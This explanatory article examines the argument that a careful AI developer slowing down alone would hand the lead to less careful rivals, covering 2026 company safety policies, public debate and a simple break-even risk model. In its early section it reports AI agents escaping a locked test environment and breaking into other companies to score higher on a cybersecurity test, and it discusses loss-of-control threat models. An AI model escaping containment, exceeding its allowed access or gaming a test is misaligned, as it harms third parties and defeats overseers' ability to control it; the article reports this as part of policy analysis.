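# Would slowing down alone hand frontier AI to less careful rivals?

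## What is the argument against slowing down alone?

A common objection to restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is that if a careful company or country slows down while others carry on, a careless company or a hostile government will take the lead, and the world will be less safe than if the careful one had kept going. The objection concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. As of December 2026, the leading builders are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, compete with them, and Chinese companies are somewhat behind.

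Building a frontier model takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. It also takes methods, which spread to other developers. A developer that is behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run or change the model. A developer at the frontier therefore has to keep renewing its lead, and slowing down appears to put that lead at risk.

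### Why a developer might want to slow down

Two disclosures in 2026 gave concrete reasons for wanting more time. In April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists both among the events behind the industry's growing interest in a slowdown. A criminal or a hostile state could misuse a model like Mythos. Nobody had asked the OpenAI agents to attack those companies, so they raised a different worry, loss of control.

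Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, has lagged behind these capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could hijack machines across the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

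Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safety work takes time at every stage, and that developers who run out of time before the next stage will build something they cannot control. AI systems can do much of the alignment research, and faster than people, but they also need time to do it.

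### What counts as slowing down

A pause stops work that raises capabilities, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing means running that work below full speed without stopping it. Amodei uses the word in this sense and says he does not mean a halt to training. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, use it more loosely. In *How to pace the US frontier*, they count a temporary pause as one way of pacing. Their proposals for American law help separate several steps that people tend to lump together.

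A developer can decline to train a stronger model. Lifland and colleagues describe a version in which the government would temporarily forbid companies to improve their frontier models, including those only their own staff use. It could enforce the ban by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A developer can also keep training, but more slowly. For this approach, Lifland and colleagues suggest reserving, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish. If both are shares of the same total, about 5% remains for everything else.

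A company that withholds a finished model from outsiders, as Anthropic was doing with Mythos in April 2026, can still use it to develop the next one. A limit on internal use would prevent this. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might use for AI research only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Such a rule would have a real effect, because Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June, according to Axios.

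The objection is strongest against a halt to training, since every month of it lets followers narrow the gap. It is much weaker against withholding a release, because a company that withholds a model loses sales but keeps its lead in capabilities, and its rivals get no outputs to distil. Developers have nonetheless slowed development itself. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped, and Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

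### One company or one country

It also matters whether a company or a country slows down. An American company's nearest rivals are mostly other American companies, and the US government could in principle require them all to slow down together, but no authority above countries could require the same of them.

American politicians who make the argument have China in mind as the rival. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the country had to stay ahead. Qi (2026) relayed both remarks from Reuters reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese experts Qi quotes see both American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop as ways to contain China, so Beijing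 may not see a slowdown as the sacrifice it appears to be in Washington.

The objection can still apply to a country even when it doesn't apply to the companies within it. If one law slowed every American company, careful companies wouldn't lose ground to careless American ones, but Chinese companies would gain on all of them. Lifland and colleagues expect that gain to be smaller than it first appears, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and weaker methods to steal.

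### The 2023 letter and the first objections

The best-known early proposal for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public and verifiable pause by all key actors, rather than by one alone, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) noted that they did not explain how verification would work. Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by building systems that may be uncontrollable. Critics replied that year that some governments would stay out of any realistic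 pause, and that a partial one would backfire. They argued that the least safety-minded researchers would move to laboratories in countries with looser rules, illegal laboratories would rent hardware abroad, and governments outside the pause would promote AI to leap ahead while they could. Progress in those countries, they added, would also set a deadline for the countries that had paused.

The institute's answer works only for a short pause, and the institute conceded that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months. A pause short enough that no one loses the lead may therefore not achieve much. Amodei separately argued that the models available at the time of the 2023 proposal were too weak to deceive anyone in earnest or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them, however long they had. He thinks this is no longer a problem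 with current models. The worry about who would continue development during a pause remains.

### The four premises

Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. If one company or country slows down, others will continue.
2. One of those others will then reach dangerous capabilities first, or will gain more influence over how people use them.
3. That rival is less careful than the party that slowed down, or is hostile.
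4. The resulting harm outweighs the safety that slowing down would have gained.

Few people in the industry dispute that others would continue if one company slowed down. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing everyone together. By one rough count that Mowshowitz cites, the signers made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they included Amodei and Pachocki. Axios likened their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would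 be better off if both stopped. The statement is good evidence of what insiders expect of each other, but weaker evidence of what a rival would do if a leader stopped, because hardly anyone has seen that happen.

A milder form of the premise about who gets there first concerns influence. Amodei has long described Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which a company that builds carefully and still succeeds commercially can force its competitors to compete on safety. A company that falls behind loses some of that influence, even if no rival reaches a dangerous capability any sooner.

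*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that it matters a great deal which company leads, because the risk depends on the developer as well as the technology. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards, and whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trained and inspected it. *Three Points About AI Safety*, by the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is reckless by nature. Precautions such as extra monitoring or a delayed training run cost money, and a company can afford them only while it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up, and companies would turn to riskier strategies. A slowdown might therefore make the field less careful even if the rivals were as well-meaning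 as the leader.

The last premise is a comparison, and someone can accept the other three and still reject it. If the careful developer's own next model would probably escape its control, keeping the lead protects nobody, and a rival's extra carelessness adds little to the danger. Carlsmith makes this point against opponents of restraint, writing that if they grant that humanity might survive in some realistic scenarios only by holding back, their plan for those scenarios amounts to dying. Decker, by contrast, sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, and on that estimate a pause today would add little safety.

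Together, the four premises describe a worst case of delay, in which the danger comes from what other developers do while the careful one waits. Delay also does harm when the whole world stops at once. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and any slowdown in medical progress means more such deaths. The harm in the four premises, however, arises only if some developers keep going. If every developer stops for six months, their order stays roughly the same, but if only the most careful one stops, the others move up to six months closer to it. A person can therefore consistently want a joint pause and oppose a solitary one.

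### Saving the lead for later

The blogger Scott Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but opposes stopping alone. In the autumn of 2026 he coined the name SURA, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for the position he rejects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition: companies that take alignment seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do, their employees should resign, and countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI even if others race on. Alexander doubts that a worldwide pause will come, and he wants a fallback. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of the case but calls this its strongest point.

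The fallback is also a plan to slow down, but later. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies race ahead and widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Under this plan, the lead gives them time for safety work, and a company that slows down now uses up that time too early. Buterin objects that the plan differs only in tone from an openly nationalist one. In both, people who are sure of their own goodness accelerate to get there before the people they distrust, and their opponents can reason the same way.

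Alexander answered with analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces. A country may wish for a world without nuclear weapons and still refuse to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs, and a person can hate war without asking Ukraine to surrender. Pace offers different analogies, including one in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government and a second militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second militia. The army or arsenal in Alexander's cases protects the people who hold it, whereas Pace's militia threatens the government whatever its intentions. Which analogy fits AI depends on how likely a careful developer is to keep control of what it builds.

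Both men are arguing about a company that stops for good. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a more limited pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others do not follow its example. A rival could then gain ground only during the pause. Irving also disputes Alexander's game theory. He argues that persuading companies to agree to a conditional pause is not strictly easier than persuading them simply to pause, because a conditional promise commits them to act on ambiguous evidence that they must interpret with game theory, and companies tend not to do that.

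Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes much the same for a country. The United States would pause AI research, partly to show China that it was serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei, to whom Lifland was replying, still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

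## Who has relied on the argument, and what did they decide?

In February 2026, months before Amodei published his essays, Anthropic used the argument to justify withdrawing a promise to pause that it had made in 2023. OpenAI had already written a weaker form of the argument into its own rules. By the end of the year, both Amodei and President Donald Trump were using the argument, but they drew different conclusions from it.

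### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. No AI company had published such a framework before. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have since done the same in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. If a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop development and release until they were.

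Anthropic's policy always had an exception. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, did not require an emergency. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was on course to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, and Anthropic would then press the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe that the promise was firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day that version came out, that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if others did not match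 them. He granted that readers could easily have got a different impression.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the promise and moved the argument from the footnote to the introduction. The introduction describes a collective action problem in which the total risk depends on several developers and one of them cannot lower it much alone. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise based on a forecast. The introduction does not estimate how long a pause could last before rivals took the lead, or how much the pause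 might improve safety.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a weaker claim at the time. He said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). A pause that helps no one is wasteful but not dangerous, and the argument in the introduction depends on it being dangerous.

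Anthropic had another reason for the change that would apply even to a company with no competitors. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a halt, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Several stricter measures became "industry-wide recommendations" that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. One of them is security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, or trained parameters. The collective-action reason applies poorly to this measure, because a developer that protects its weights also protects its lead, whatever its rivals do. Karnofsky gave more practical reasons for caution about such promises. He wrote that even the existing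 protections had taken great effort, and that some standards stricter than the one Anthropic recommends, such as Level 5 on the research organisation RAND's security scale, are not currently possible.

### What Anthropic still promises

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic lists three situations in which it will adjust to its competitors. The table is based on version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

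| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
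| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

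The first promise resembles the plan Buterin describes, in which a careful company builds up a lead and uses it for safety near the end. The third is part of Amodei's "race to the top". No promise covers the case the argument describes, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is ahead or close behind, so Anthropic may carry on in that case. It may also carry on when it cannot tell which case it is in, since each promise depends on clear or strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack such information and have to use its judgement.

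In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Under the July version of its policy, it is to "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In November Amodei disclosed a training delay.

Anthropic might find that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and still go ahead, partly because other developers' systems would pose much of that risk anyway. If it does, it must use its regular risk report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the report.

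The later revisions are mostly procedural, but one postpones the point at which Anthropic's promises to delay could apply. In July the company specified that a model has not crossed the "double speed" threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and says this has been hard to define.

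### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but liked it more after studying it closely. They agree that the collective action problem is real. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise formally and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company will not keep.

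That preference rests on their openly stated guess that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case. They still think dropping the promise makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have had greater consequences for the company's reputation, and perhaps greater regulatory consequences. An actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to tackle the collective problem. A report in which a company finds the risk unacceptable and defends the release anyway will not have that effect.

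They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's framework will copy its retreat but not its new openness. They argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had. Amodei's later three-step plan for pacing the whole industry partly addresses that complaint. Anthropic could act on their other suggestions without anyone else's cooperation. It could promise a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or require the board to approve any release above a certain capability.

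### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI adopted its competitor clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, in a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it rigorously confirmed the facts, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements". Critics focused on that line, Fortune (2025) reported.

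The clause requires more evidence than Anthropic required of itself in February 2026, because the careless rival must already exist. Its reasoning is clearest for misuse, since OpenAI's refusals protect few people if criminals can get the same help from an unguarded model elsewhere. The reasoning mostly fails for loss of control, because a model that escapes its developer is an additional danger even if another has already escaped. Having to stay more careful than the rival keeps companies from lowering their safeguards indefinitely. But several careful companies could all use the clause to lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, unless the condition about overall risk held them back.

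*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after its Astra model approached the highest danger level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards.

Semafor, reporting on Anthropic's dropped pledge, noted that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had recently suggested that no single developer could slow down without action from regulators. Taken literally, that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI later stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on making them safer and more secure, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's own post. OpenAI said the decision put it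 at a competitive disadvantage, and it still argues that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. Its pause also makes Williams and Freund's guess about Anthropic look less likely to be right than it did in March, because a leading developer can evidently stop for a while without a promise that requires it to.

### The June 2026 post

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. They reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, much of it written by Claude, though they acknowledged that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. They also cited outside tests in which the length of tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling about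 every four months.

Favaro and Clark thought an effective slowdown would probably be good, but wrote that everyone could end up less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". Their post asked for the option of a global pause and the means to check that others had stopped, though news reports presented it as a call for a pause. If those means existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause once other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

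They wrote that a pause by one laboratory is "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", because it would change which company leads without starting the wider deliberation that the world needs. This objection would hold even if the next company were just as careful as Anthropic. Williams and Freund had already given one possible reply, that a leading company's pause might itself start the deliberation. Both views are predictions about politics, and Anthropic's post contains no evidence for its prediction.

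### Pausing only if China does

Amodei applied the argument to the United States as a whole in a post on X on 6 December 2026. He said the American industry should not pause by itself but should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him as rating the chances of such a pause "very low", especially the chances of sustaining it, "but we should try". The post was more favorable to a pause than his November essay, which treated one as undesirable as well as infeasible.

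Anthropic's CEO thought a different course was more realistic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. He expected that democracies would slow down while using security measures and export controls to constrain China, and that China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. If China does have its own reasons to hold back, the US would lose less by slowing down than the argument assumes.

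The week before, Anthropic had announced some slowing of its own, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. It did so without waiting for China, so Amodei objects to a unilateral pause but not to every unilateral delay. The wait is much shorter than the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggest for a similar rule.

China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded on 8 December. She called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus, and said countries must keep AI from getting out of control. In the remarks The News International quotes, she neither accepted nor ruled out a pause.

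Trump rejected calls for a pause on the ground that restrictions would give China an edge, in line with what Johnson and Bessent had said in September. That month he had also responded to Amodei's first essay by declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) cites the remark with approval in the opinion piece *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Leavy argues that a country can win by owning the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. Amodei wants inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, none of which suits open-weight models. Leavy adds that China already leads in open-weight models, and that people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Little of this argument concerns accidents, and all of it could be true even if Chinese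 developers were more careful than American ones. It gives a reason to fear the loss of American influence, but someone who mainly fears that people will lose control of AI would need another reason to oppose slowing down.

Amodei and Trump both expect China to keep developing AI, but Amodei supports some slowing of American companies while Trump rejects restrictions. How much delay is too much also depends on how large the American lead is and how dangerous the next models are.

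### The charge of self-interest

The argument suits the companies that make it, and critics raised this most when Anthropic was about to sell shares. Days before the June post, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a value approaching $1 trillion, and it went public on 19 November. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing, and Nolan also mentioned the two events together. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the post was more strategic marketing than a concrete attempt to rein in developers, though he thought the productivity gains were probably real.

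A company that would gladly stop if everyone did, but will not stop alone, can look responsible without losing customers as long as the others decline. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *When AI builds itself*, summed up Anthropic's stance as racing ahead without knowing how to solve alignment because less cautious actors would otherwise win. "Which less cautious actors, Anthropic?" the commenter asked. Anthropic had defended the February rewrite as a pragmatic response to political and competitive changes and denied giving in to market pressure.

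Anthropic may have a commercial motive for arguing against slowing down alone, but that would not make the argument wrong. If a careless rival would take the lead when Anthropic stopped, it would do so whether Anthropic's managers cared about safety or the share price. Scott Alexander also opposes stopping alone, so the view is not limited to companies that sell AI.

The motive does affect how far to trust the company on the facts. Outsiders cannot easily check how dangerous an unreleased model is or how far behind Anthropic's rivals are, and under the appendix Anthropic judges whether its own lead is still "significant". Williams and Freund complain that the company sets its own safety goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy does require outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic to examine any risk report that covers a highly capable model and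 omits important information. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review at other times. The reviewers publish their findings, but the company decides whether to proceed.

Actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than statements. A 14-day wait is modest evidence, and OpenAI's pause in training is rather stronger.

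## Under what conditions would slowing down alone raise the risk?

A slowdown by one developer could leave everyone less safe, as Anthropic warned in June, or it could leave everyone safer. The outcome depends on five quantities, which combine through simple arithmetic.

Take a careful developer and one rival, both heading for a level of AI capability at which a catastrophe becomes possible. The catastrophe might be AI that escapes human control, or a person or government that uses AI to kill or subjugate people on a huge scale. Assume for now that the risk depends only on who reaches that level first. The five quantities are:

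- **q0**, the chance that the rival arrives first if the careful developer keeps pace
- **q1**, the chance that the rival arrives first if the careful developer slows down
- **c0**, the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer arrives first at full speed
- **g**, the amount by which slowing down lowers that risk
- **r**, the risk of catastrophe if the rival arrives first

### The break-even condition

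If the careful developer keeps pace, the total risk is

(1 − q0)c0 + q0r

The first term covers the cases in which the careful developer arrives first, and the second covers those in which the rival does. If the careful developer slows down, the total risk is

(1 − q1)(c0 − g) + q1r

Subtracting the first total from the second gives the change in risk from slowing down. The terms in r leave (q1 − q0)r, the terms in c0 leave −(q1 − q0)c0, and the safety gain leaves −(1 − q1)g. Slowing down therefore raises the total risk only when

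(q1 − q0)(r − c0) > (1 − q1)g

The left side is the risk that slowing down adds, which equals the extra chance that the rival arrives first multiplied by the extra danger if it does. The right side is the benefit, which equals the safety gained multiplied by the chance that the careful developer still arrives first and can use it.

Slowing down adds risk through the rival only if it makes the rival more likely to win and the rival is less careful. If the careful developer's lead is long enough to survive the slowdown, or the rival was going to win anyway, q1 equals q0 and this added risk is zero, even if the rival is reckless. It is also zero if the rival is just as careful, however much ground the careful developer loses. If the developer slows down so much that the rival becomes certain to win, it gets no benefit, because it never uses the extra safety. Slowing down is then the worse choice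 if the rival is even slightly less careful.

The condition concerns only the risk of catastrophe, not who gets the rewards of winning, though people who argue about races often mix the two. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, models two sides that are equally likely to lose control of the AI they build. Each side prefers to build if the other is building, but only because the winner gets a prize. The chance of losing control is the same whether one side builds or both do, so neither makes the world safer by joining in.

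A state that values winning the AI race may still do better by pausing alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, weigh the harm from losing control against the value of winning safely, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find a "unilateral break threshold", a level of harm above which a state should pause even if its rival carries on. The threshold depends on how far ahead the state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how certain both are that they can build superintelligence. Because the threshold is based on one state's interests, it cannot show whether that state's pause would lower the risk for everyone.

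### A worked example

Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of arriving first if the careful developer keeps pace, and a 50% chance if it slows down (q0 = 0.2 and q1 = 0.5). If the careful developer arrives first at full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and slowing down cuts this by five percentage points (c0 = 0.20 and g = 0.05). The numbers in this example and its variations are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

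| Risk if the rival arrives first (r) | Total risk if the developer keeps pace | Total risk if it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 22.5% |
| 25% | 21% | 20% |

With r at 30%, slowing down adds 3 percentage points of risk (0.3 × 0.10) and removes 2.5 (0.5 × 0.05), so it is slightly worse. With r at 25%, it adds only 1.5 points and is better. The two choices are equally risky when r is about 28.3%. The rival is less careful in both rows of the table, so a person who knows only that cannot tell which choice is safer.

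The answer is just as sensitive to the other quantities. With r still at 30%, slowing down becomes the safer choice if it cuts the developer's own risk by seven points instead of five. It also becomes safer if the rival's chance of arriving first rises to only 45% and the safety gain stays at five points. A developer has some control over this chance because it can decide how long to slow down as events unfold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models a leader that can pause until either safety research or its rival catches up.

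A small mistake about the rival can therefore lead a developer to the wrong choice, and developers have a reason to overestimate a rival's risk. An article in Lawfare points out that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Suppose the developer in the example estimates the rival's risk at 30% when it is really 20%, the same as its own. It calculates that slowing down would raise the total risk from 22% to 22.5%, so it carries on. In fact, slowing down would have lowered the total risk from 20% to 17.5%.

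### If the rival responds

So far, r has been the same whatever the careful developer does, but a rival under less pressure may take more care. Suppose r is 30% if the careful developer keeps pace but falls to 28% if it slows down. The total risk is then 21.5% from slowing down and 22% from keeping pace, so slowing down is safer. The rival arrives first half the time in this example, so a two-point drop in r lowers the total risk by one point, which outweighs the half-point disadvantage that slowing down would otherwise have.

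When r changes in this way, the benefit side of the condition gains a term. If r0 is the rival's risk when the careful developer keeps pace and r1 is its risk when the developer slows down, slowing down raises the total risk only when

(q1 − q0)(r0 − c0) > (1 − q1)g + q1(r0 − r1)

The new term grows with q1, so a change in the rival's care matters most when the developer is likely to lose its lead by slowing down.

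Several authors expect rivals to be less likely to race if a careful developer slows down, which would make slowing down safer. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which competitors slow down when a company credibly commits to moving more cautiously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races may convince its opponents that they have to race too. They take no position on whether to race against an opponent that would certainly race no matter what, because they think no real opponent is like that. If they are right, estimates of r based on today's rivals may reflect behaviour that the careful developer's own speed helped to cause.

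Governments could also respond to a pause. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that the case against stopping alone ignores what a pause might lead others to do. It cites the reaction to Claude Mythos in Germany, where Claudia Plattner, head of the federal cybersecurity office, called for a German AI safety institute. The example shows that an event at one company can influence a senior official abroad, but Plattner was reacting to a dangerous model, and a pause might get less attention.

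If Decker is right that companies become more reckless when a leader gives up its lead, r would rise instead. An increase from 30% to 32% would bring the total risk of slowing down to 23.5%. In Gan's calibrated model of competing laboratories (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), rivals may slow down or speed up depending on the size of the commercial prize.

Keeping pace with a careless rival carries its own risk, because the careful developer may have to copy some of the carelessness. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post from 2018, models a developer that can move resources from safety to capabilities. The developer doesn't mind whether it or its rival builds a safe system, as long as one of them does. In one case, it starts behind a reckless rival. As it moves resources to capabilities, its chance of winning rises steadily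 and its chance of building a safe system falls steadily. When it divides its resources the same way as the rival, its chance of winning reaches one half and its chance of building a safe system drops to the rival's level.

The post originally gave the wrong answer for this case, and a commenter corrected it with the author's agreement. The corrected answer is that the developer should give up safety only until its chance of winning reaches one quarter, and should give up none if it starts above that. This holds however reckless the rival is, because a more reckless rival makes winning more valuable but also means the developer must sacrifice more safety to match it, and these effects cancel out. The exact threshold depends on the straight-line assumptions, but more generally, a rival's recklessness does not automatically justify going faster when that means becoming more like the rival.

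### How much safety the delay gains

The safety gain, g, is probably the hardest of the five quantities to estimate. Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. He separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. Slowing down gives researchers longer to prepare for the stronger model, but it also keeps each current model in use for longer. If the researchers learned very little in that time, g would be negative, and slowing down could raise the risk even if the rival were equally careful.

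A delay may also be too short to achieve much. In Gan's scenario, built on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month. Without any safety research, the risk from the most capable model in the scenario would be about 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer devotes all its compute to safety, so the work takes about 17 months. The developer has 30 months before a rival could overtake it, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet the limit in time.

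How a developer uses a delay matters as well as how long it lasts. A developer that slows down without moving anyone to safety work may give up part of its lead for a small gain. It may gain much more from the same number of months if it moves most of its researchers and compute to safety. The timing matters too, if Amodei is right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little.

### If the loser's AI is dangerous too

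The condition assumes that only the first superintelligent system matters. The reasoning is that if its developer controls it, it could stop later systems from doing harm, and if nobody controls it, the catastrophe has already happened. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes this assumption openly and notes that the results change if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. If the risk is then high enough, each side can prefer to pause regardless of what the other does.

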